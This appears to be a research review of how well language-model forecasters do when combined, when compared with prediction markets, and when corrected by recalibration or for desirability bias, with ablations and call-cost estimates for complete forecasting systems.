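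Tao and colleagues' models were much better, but one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, was sometimes badly overconfident. Events it gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. In one case, it mistook undated pages about a 2018 American football match for news about the upcoming one, while the other three models read the same pages correctly. An error like that has little effect on a median. But the median's advantage over the mean was only 0.004, which could easily be chance on 144 questions.

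### How far the models trail prediction markets

Douven also compared the models with Manifold's prices, using a larger set of 208 questions. Their mean forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, better than any of the fifteen models, whose scores averaged 0.342. Relative to the market, the mean forecast did slightly worse, with a score 2.01 times the market's, compared with an average of 1.95 times for the individual models. Its ratio is higher because Douven compared each model with the market price at the end of that model's training data, but compared the mean forecast with the price at the latest of those dates, when traders knew the most.

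The dates do not match well. By August 2025, the date used for the mean, 156 of the 208 questions had resolved. For those questions, the last price before that date is the closing price, which often reflects a nearly settled outcome. Closing prices scored 0.098 over the whole set. If closing prices were about equally accurate for questions that resolved early and late, the market scored about 0.23 on the 52 questions that were still open.

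The models had an unfair advantage on the resolved questions too, since their training data might have contained the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% on 70% of the questions that had resolved by its training cutoff, but on only 44% of those that resolved later. The four models with the earliest cutoffs avoid both problems, because none of the questions had resolved by then. Their scores were 1.63 to 1.80 times the market's (lower is better), although about a quarter of those markets had no bets yet and were scored at their starting price, usually 50%. The market was clearly better, but the estimate that it was twice as good is unreliable.

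With current news, the gap was smaller. The mean of Tao and colleagues' four models scored 1.24 times as high as the market.

### What learned weights learn

A logistic regression scored best in Douven's study. It takes a weighted sum of the fifteen forecasts and converts it to a probability. Douven fitted the weights on 160 earlier questions and tested them on the 94 later ones. The regression scored 0.241, a small neural network 0.264, and the mean 0.313.

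Most of this improvement requires no knowledge of the events. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, which achieves almost 90% of the regression's gain over the mean. The neural network scored worse than always answering 50%. Both pools did distinguish somewhat between events that happened and events that did not. Given one of each, the regression gave the higher probability to the event that happened 63% of the time, and the network did so 66% of the time.

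The regression gave nine of the fifteen models a negative weight, so a high forecast from one of them lowers the result. Douven also had a program search for simple formulas that imitate the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's forecast from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(Gemini Pro − Claude Haiku))

The formula scored 0.243 on the 94 questions. Since the difference lies between −1 and 1, the result is always between 27% and 73%, so the formula can't make a very confident mistake. The test was not entirely fair, because the data used to find the formula included 48 of the 94 questions.

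Subtracting one model's forecast from another's removes a yes-bias or desirability bias if it is the same size in both models, which averaging cannot do. But subtraction also removes the information the forecasts share. When both models correctly give an event a 95% probability, the formula returns 50%. Negative weights are therefore a crude remedy for shared bias, unless the pool also keeps some of that shared information.

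Douven argues that the regression gives larger weights to models whose errors differ from the others'. The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with the independence of its errors and at −0.08 with its accuracy rank. With only fifteen models, a correlation as strong as the first would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The regression was also fitted on questions whose answers some models may have memorised, so the weights may partly reflect which models had the outcomes in their training data.

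### Can two weaker models beat a stronger one?

Peng and colleagues tested learned pools on far more data, from ForecastBench. This benchmark collects open questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and regularly updated datasets, records forecasts by models and people, and scores them as the questions resolve. Their version covers 30 rounds from July 2024 to June 2026, with 8,556 questions and 313 combinations of model, prompt and supplied information. Some questions combine events, such as rain in two cities, and have parts such as "rain in both" and "rain only in the first". Counting each part separately gives 22,162 yes/no items.

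No model answered every question, so Peng and colleagues formed 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 models that had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. They used half of each group's questions to fit weights and the other half for testing. They then identified the model with the best Brier score in each group and tried every pair of the remaining models. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair with learned weights matched or beat the best model.

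That result depends on choosing the winning pair after seeing its test score. The largest group contains 136 eligible pairs, and the best of 136 will look good partly through luck. The best single model was also chosen by its test score, which offsets some of this advantage, but a user has to choose a pair before the questions resolve. With learned weights, 28% of all 1,121 pairs matched or beat the best single model, compared with only 6% with a plain average. Pairs with learned weights came within 5% of the best model's score 65% of the time, which could make them worthwhile when that model is expensive or unavailable.

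The random split into halves may also have made the test too easy. It could put "rain in both cities" in one half and "rain only in the first" in the other, so the weights were sometimes fitted on items closely related to the test items.

Judging by the weights, much of the gain came from lowering the forecasts. In a stricter version of the test, with at least 4,000 shared items per group, the weights of the best pairs add up to between 0.66 and 0.79. If both models forecast 60%, the pooled forecast is between 40% and 48%. In one group, the pool added 0.59 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecast to 0.07 times Llama 3 70B's, so Llama could move the result by at most 7.5 percentage points. This pool scored 0.141, well ahead of the group's best single model, Claude 3 Opus, at 0.168. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone had scored worse than Opus, so most of the improvement probably came from shrinking Sonnet's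 forecasts.

Combined questions may explain why shrinking works so well. If a question lists all four combinations of rain and no rain in two cities, exactly one happens, so three of the four items resolve no. A model that overrates the probability of whatever it is asked about would give forecasts that are too high on most of them. Weights fitted to these items could do badly on questions that mostly resolve yes.

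Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating the weaker models one at a time does not generally explain the improvement. But they compared the best single model's raw forecasts with pools that could adjust to past outcomes. A fairer comparison would also use past outcomes to correct the overall level of the best model's forecasts.

Adding more models made little difference. The number of successful groups was 11 with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five, even though larger pools offer many more combinations to choose from.

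### Why different models make the same mistakes

The benefit of a plain average depends on how much the models disagree. The four models in Tao and colleagues' study had an average score of 0.225, and the mean of their forecasts scored 0.219. By the averaging identity, these scores imply that any two models' forecasts typically differed by about 12 percentage points. Averaging an unlimited number of similar models would still score about 0.217, far behind the market's 0.176. The models share errors that averaging cannot remove, and the formula in the theory section separates these from the errors that it does remove.

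Three of the four models misread the same evidence when forecasting whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All four had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, yet these three put the chance between 43% and 60%. The market put it at 6%, and the threshold was not passed. Any average of the three forecasts would have been at least 43%, far above the market's price.

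More often, the models lacked a fact. Tao and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash examine the forecasts that trailed the market most, and it attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. Gemini had access to the outcomes and was itself one of the four forecasters, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The models' mean forecast was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its discrimination, which also suggests that the models lacked information.

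Changing the source of news may help more than adding another model. Switching the search service changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models differed by 0.027 when they read the same results. The four search services mostly found different pages, with about four in five pages appearing in only one service's results. Tao and colleagues suggest pooling the services' results but did not test this.

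Accuracy and diversity can also conflict. According to Peng and colleagues, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest models' forecasts can be highly correlated, and that somewhat weaker but more distinctive models can add useful information. A user with a budget for ten forecasts might therefore do better with a mixed group than with the ten most accurate models.

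### Adding the market price

When a prediction market covers the question, a user can average the models' forecast with the price. Tao and colleagues tried two such blends.

| Weight on the models' mean | Brier score, last forecast | Brier score, all forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| 50% | 0.189 | 0.205 |
| 20% | 0.179 | 0.200 |
| 0% (market price alone) | 0.176 | 0.199 |

The published scores are enough to estimate the models' best weight with the formula given earlier for the reversed question. The estimate is slightly below zero for the last forecasts and about 2% over all forecasts, so the models added essentially nothing to the price on these questions.

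Blending the model's forecast with the market price does make it less sensitive to wording, because the price doesn't depend on how the user phrases the prompt. In the opening example, "promising" and "ill-conceived" produced forecasts of 66% and 54%. With a 20% weight on the model, the gap shrinks from 12 points to 2.4. But a user with access to the price could use it alone, and most questions in a company's project plan have no market.

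### Showing a model another forecast

A user can show a model someone else's forecast and let it revise its own, instead of averaging the forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 and Claude 2, showing each model the human crowd's median forecast after its first answer.

| Model | First forecast | Revised after seeing the human median | Plain average of first forecast and human median |
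|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models improved, but the plain average was significantly better than either model's revised forecasts. The models did respond sensibly to the crowd's forecast, moving further when they had started further from it.

The result was similar for a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, when Tao and colleagues let it see market prices and trade on them. Its forecasts moved about halfway to the market's prices, and its score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's. The 50% blend in the previous table was 0.006 worse than the market, although it used the mean of four models instead of one.

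In these experiments, a model is given a human forecast or a price, but the models do not talk to one another. Discussion could help if one model has found a fact the others missed. It could also lead every model to repeat the first confident mistake, which would make their errors more correlated, so averaging would cancel less of the error. A fair test would collect the models' forecasts before and after discussion and compare the two averages. Douven leaves such exchanges to future work.

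### Welcome and unwelcome outcomes

None of these four studies separates welcome from unwelcome outcomes in its main results, so their scores cannot show whether combining models reduces desirability bias. Combining forecasts can improve the Brier score by cancelling random errors, even if the combined forecast overestimates the probability of welcome outcomes as much as before. A plain average reduces this bias only if the models are biased in different directions, as explained in the theory section.

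Several people could divide the questions fairly easily by labelling each outcome as welcome, unwelcome or neither before it is known. In Schoenegger and colleagues' list, an extension of the November 2023 pause in fighting between Israel and Hamas is clearly welcome, and an American combat death in the Red Sea is clearly unwelcome. Bitcoin reaching $40,000 is harder to label. Many sports questions would count as neither, and sports matches make up more than half of the forecasts in ForecastGym.

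For each group, a researcher would then subtract the share of events that happened from the average forecast. In the additive model, the average of the two differences estimates the yes-bias, and half the gap between them estimates the desirability bias. For example, if forecasts are 18 points too high for welcome events and 2 points too high for unwelcome ones, the yes-bias is 10 points and the desirability bias is 8.

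With a typical forecast error of 0.45, reliably detecting an 8-point desirability bias would take about 125 questions in each group, and a 5-point bias about 320. ForecastBench has enough questions for this, although related questions would reduce the effective sample size. The result would still need careful interpretation, because models might overestimate the probability of welcome events for reasons other than desirability, such as outdated information about peace talks.

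### Pairing models with opposite biases

A user could also combine models whose biases run in opposite directions. On OptimismBench, the implied yes-bias was about +6.5 points for GPT-5.4-mini and −4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so weighting the first at 38% and the second at 62% would cancel the two biases. None of the studies here tests such a pair on resolved questions, and biases measured on invented scenarios may not carry over to them. For yes-bias, asking each model about both the event and its complement is a more direct solution because it doesn't require finding two models with opposite biases.

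Combining models is more interesting for desirability bias, which reversing the question does not remove. If two models make the same forecasts except for desirability biases of +8 and −8 points, averaging them cancels both biases and improves the Brier score by 0.0064. However, it is difficult to find a second model with the opposite bias. In Betley and colleagues' test about the AI bubble, Claude models favoured Anthropic and Gemini showed a slight tendency the other way, but the case is narrow and the effects are small.

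A researcher could look for a better pair of models by measuring each model's desirability bias on one set of labelled questions and testing the chosen pair on a later set. The later set is essential because chance probably explains some of the difference between the two models with the most opposite measured biases among many, and because a new version of either model could change its bias again.

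## Complete forecasting systems: how much each correction contributes

A complete forecasting system combines several remedies, such as searching for news, asking for reasons on both sides, averaging several forecasts and adjusting the result with a formula. Researchers can't tell from the system's overall score which ones helped, but they can find out by removing one and scoring the system again on the same questions.

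### Reasons on both sides in a 2024 system

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early complete forecasting system. Under its main prompt, GPT-4 rephrased the question, argued for and against the event, weighed the arguments and made a first forecast. It then checked whether it was over- or underconfident, considered base rates and revised the forecast. The system collected three forecasts from GPT-4, each with a different prompt, and three from a version of GPT-4 trained on forecasts that had beaten the human crowd. It combined the six with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of outliers.

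On 914 questions that opened after the models' training data ended, the system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd. Removing the specially trained model raised the system's score to 0.186, and removing news as well raised it to 0.206, almost the same as the 0.208 that GPT-4 got with a basic prompt and no news. News improved the score by about 0.020 and the extra training by 0.007, while the elaborate prompt improved it by at most 0.002, well within the margin of error. The prompt might help more when the model is also given news, but Halawi and colleagues did not test that separately.

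They also tried two standard recalibration methods, which did not help because the forecasts were already well calibrated. But the system rarely gave very low probabilities, and they suspected that safety training had taught the model to hedge.

### The AIA Forecaster and its component tests

Bridgewater AIA Labs published a system in November 2025 that tries to correct this hedging. As *AIA Forecaster* describes it, the system has four steps:

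1. Ten runs of a model, by default OpenAI's o3, search for news independently. Each run chooses its next query after reading the earlier results, and ends with a probability and its reasoning.
2. A supervisor, which is another use of the model, reads the ten sets of reasoning, looks for disagreements (for example, about a base rate) and runs searches to settle them.
3. The supervisor proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. If its confidence is high, the new forecast replaces the average of the ten. Otherwise the average stands.
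4. A fixed formula moves the result away from 50%.

None of the steps reverses the question or rewrites it neutrally. The table shows the component tests on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Part | Brier score without it | Brier score with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 | −0.0090 |
| Averaging ten forecasts | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | −0.0042 |
| Supervisor | 0.1140 | 0.1125 | −0.0015 |
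| Recalibration | 0.1125 | 0.1076 | −0.0049 |

Search helped most, but how much it helped depended on its quality. With the weaker of two search services and a fixed set of three queries, the system scored 0.1217, barely better than with no search. Search made a much larger difference in a live test on 64 prediction markets that closed within days, where no outcome could leak. The system scored 0.100 with search. Without it, the system scored 0.361, far worse than always answering 50%.

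The plain mean, the median and the trimmed mean of the ten forecasts scored within 0.0004 of one another.

The evidence for the supervisor is the weakest. Its gain of 0.0015 is smaller than the gap between two published scores for a single, unaveraged forecast (0.1182 and 0.1199). On a harder set of 1,610 market questions, the full system scored 0.1258 and a version without the supervisor scored 0.1242. These scores come from separate tests, so the difference may be chance, but they don't suggest a benefit. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the same kind of supervisor did worse than a simple mean in another system, but doesn't give the figures.

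The supervisor helps only when it searches. A model that combined the ten forecasts without searching scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

The published scores also leave it unclear whether the supervisor helps after recalibration. *AIA Forecaster* reports the same score, 0.1076, for the recalibrated plain average of the ten forecasts and for the full system with the supervisor. If both figures are right, recalibration improves the score by 0.0064 and the supervisor adds no further improvement.

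### Recalibration by moving forecasts away from 50%

The formula in the last step is a form of Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method:

corrected p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a = √3 ≈ 1.73

Extremizing pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1, in this case by multiplying their log-odds by 1.73. For a merger with a 60% forecast, 0.6 to the power 1.73 is 0.413 and 0.4 to the power 1.73 is 0.205, so the corrected forecast is 0.413/(0.413 + 0.205), or 66.9%. A forecast of 80% becomes 91.7%, 40% becomes 33.1%, and 50% stays the same.

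The change from 60% to 66.9% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than 63.4% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. They might, for two reasons. First, the model may hedge. When o3 forecast whether a swimming record would last another month, it estimated a 0.13% chance per week that someone would break it, but still lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Second, an average can be too cautious even when no single forecast is. If ten runs each find a different clue in favour of the merger and each answers 60%, a forecaster who knew all ten clues would be more confident than 60%.

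Extremizing, like the 10-point cut in the merger example, can change calibration but not discrimination. Unlike the cut, it treats an event and its complement symmetrically, so reversing every question would not change its effect on the score.

However, the gain does not occur in every system. Yuan and colleagues applied the same formula to single forecasts from GPT-5.1, and the Brier score got 1.7% worse. Murphy found no clear gain from Platt scaling with Gemini 3.1 Pro and a small one with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Newer models may hedge less. Single forecasts also contain random error that already makes some of them too extreme, and the formula magnifies that error.

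The strength of the correction also affects the score. The AIA team took √3 from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to their questions. When they fitted the scaling to Halawi and colleagues' older questions, the score on the 498 questions was 0.1104, better than with no correction but worse than with √3. The team also found that simple prompt changes did little to reduce hedging.

### Why these corrections leave desirability bias in place

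Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to both a welcome event whose true chance is 52% and an unwelcome event whose true chance is 68%. A formula whose only input is that 60% must return the same number for both events, so it can't remove the bias.

Extremizing can make the bias worse. In the ceasefire and factory example, complement averaging left forecasts of 58% and 42% for two events that each had a 50% chance. The table shows the effect of then moving the forecasts away from 50%, or of lowering both by 8 points.

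| | Ceasefire holds (welcome) | Factory closes (unwelcome) | Mean excess Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement average | 58.0% | 42.0% | 0.0064 |
| Moved away from 50% | 63.6% | 36.4% | 0.0186 |
| Lowered by 8 points | 50.0% | 34.0% | 0.0128 |

Extremizing nearly triples the loss because it amplifies the bias as if it were knowledge expressed too cautiously. On the log-odds scale, it widens any gap between welcome and unwelcome events by 73%. Lowering both forecasts corrects the ceasefire forecast but moves the factory forecast, which was already too low, further from 50%.

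Yuan and colleagues improved the overall score by 1.2% by shrinking every forecast towards zero by the same proportion. This improvement is not evidence for or against desirability bias, because the reduction would also help if the forecasts were too high for welcome and unwelcome events alike.

### A correction fitted by desirability

To remove the bias, the formula needs to know whether the event is welcome. A simple version is

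corrected log-odds = a × (raw log-odds) + b + c × v

where v is +1 for a welcome event, −1 for an unwelcome one and 0 for neither. A program would choose a, b and c to give the best Brier score on past questions. Here a corrects hedging or overconfidence, b corrects forecasts that are too high or too low in general, and c corrects desirability bias. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = −0.32, the formula returns both the ceasefire and the factory to 50%.

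Murphy tested a correction with a similar structure, which fits a separate offset for each source of questions and keeps the offsets small when there is little data. In preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5, it did slightly better than ordinary Platt scaling. Fitting the offsets by desirability label instead of by source would be a small technical change, but someone would have to label the questions.

Each record would need the question, raw forecast, model version, outcome and label. The labelers should not see the forecasts, and they need to agree on whose interests count, since a rise in oil prices is good for some users and bad for others. Asking each question in both directions would help the program separate b from c, especially when almost all the questions are about wars and defaults, because the reversal changes the sign of v but not of b.

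Correcting for desirability bias can help even with little data. With n questions about welcome outcomes, n about unwelcome ones, and a typical forecast error of 0.45, the estimate of the bias has a variance of about 0.10/n. The correction improves the expected score when this variance is smaller than the squared bias.

| Desirability bias | Questions of each kind to break even | Questions of each kind to remove 90% of the loss |
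|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 16 | 159 |
| 5 points | 41 | 405 |
| 2 points | 254 | 2,532 |

These figures assume that the questions are unrelated and that the bias is the same size on each. The fitted c would also include the effect of anything else that makes forecasts for welcome events too high. That doesn't hurt accuracy while the other cause persists, but it is a good reason to refit the formula for each new model.

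### A current system that asks the question both ways

The system that Yuan and colleagues built, partly at the same Bridgewater laboratory, does include the complement of the original question. Claude Opus 4.7 writes this reversed question, along with alternatives of which exactly one must happen and easier or harder versions of the original. A group of related questions contains 7.23 questions on average. GPT-5.1 forecasts each one separately, and the trained reconciler then revises the forecasts together.

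The reconciler's improvement of 9.3% was larger than the 6.6% from averaging ten runs, but the difference could be due to chance. The component tests suggest that the related questions contributed little to that 9.3% gain. The improvement was 8.9% when the researchers trained the reconciler on ten runs of the original question instead, and 9.7% when they stopped rewarding coherence during training. Neither result differs significantly from 9.3%.

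The paper's appendix gives a score of 0.176 for the reversed questions alone, worse than the 0.172 estimated earlier from the percentage improvements. A plain complement average would then score about 0.152 by the averaging identity, no better than the direct forecasts. A second run of the original question would have been a better use of the money, since the gain from ten runs implies that averaging two would score about 0.146.

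The reversed questions did poorly partly because their answers were noisy. Averaging ten runs of both the original and reversed questions reduced the squared gap between the sum of their probabilities and 100% by 76%, which implies that random variation caused about 85% of the squared gap before averaging.

### What tournament rankings cannot show

Forecasting tournaments for AI systems, such as the series run by Metaculus, rank complete systems. Entrants can differ in their model, search service, prompt, number of runs and method of combining forecasts all at once. Suppose excellent search improves an entrant's score by 0.009, and averaging in a reversed question worsens it by 0.001. The entrant may still win, and others may copy the reversed question even though it hurt the score.

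Murphy's comparison with leading systems on ForecastBench has the same problem. Murphy's system beat Cassi by 2.4 points on the Brier Index, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Each system had its own search and tools, so the lead can't be attributed to any one component. Two other rivals, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, each answered only one of the two sets of questions, which makes raw scores hard to compare because differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance.

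A test within Murphy's system is more informative. After each search, the model updates a set of notes with its current probability, the evidence for and against the event, and open questions. Adding these notes improved the Brier Index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 points with Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it by 0.4 points with GPT-5.4. Whether the notes appear useful could therefore depend on which model an entrant chose. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of listing evidence on both sides, because the notes include the probability and open questions too.

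Small samples add to the uncertainty. *AIA Forecaster* notes that only 48 questions in the Metaculus series allow a comparison with human forecasters. If the difference in squared error between two forecasters varies from question to question as much as it did between the control and pros-and-cons prompts, a lead of 0.03 over 48 questions could easily be due to chance. A lead of that size is larger than the gain from any single component of the AIA Forecaster on ForecastBench.

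The benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* gives every model the same search results and market prices, so its rankings compare how well models use information, not how well they find it. To measure how much a correction contributes, researchers would still need to run the same model with and without it.

### The cost of each correction

When a model searches for news, one forecast can take many model calls. In Murphy's system, a run has up to ten steps, each with its own call. To compare the remedies, the table assumes that each run takes ten calls, that writing any new questions takes one extra call, and that checking them takes another.

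| Correction | Forecasting runs | Extra calls | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Prompt for reasons on both sides | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Recalibration | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Recalibration by desirability, with a model assigning the label | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Neutral restatement | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Complement average | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Average over five wordings | 5 | 2 | 52 |
| Related questions and a trained reconciler | about 7 | 3 or more | about 75 |
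| Average of ten runs | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Average of ten runs, then a supervisor | 10 | 2 or more | 102 or more |

Recalibration adds no model calls per question, but checking that it helps the model in use requires resolved questions. A neutral restatement adds little computation because the system rewrites the question only once, before the search begins. The supervisor adds few calls, though each is long because its input includes ten sets of reasoning.

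Repeated runs account for most of the model calls. By the formula for shared error, five runs achieve 80% of the gain from unlimited repetition, and ten achieve 90%. The AIA team's results follow this pattern, with scores improving sharply up to five runs and only modestly between five and fifteen. A user who stops at five runs would make 50 calls instead of 100 and keep almost nine tenths of the gain from ten runs.
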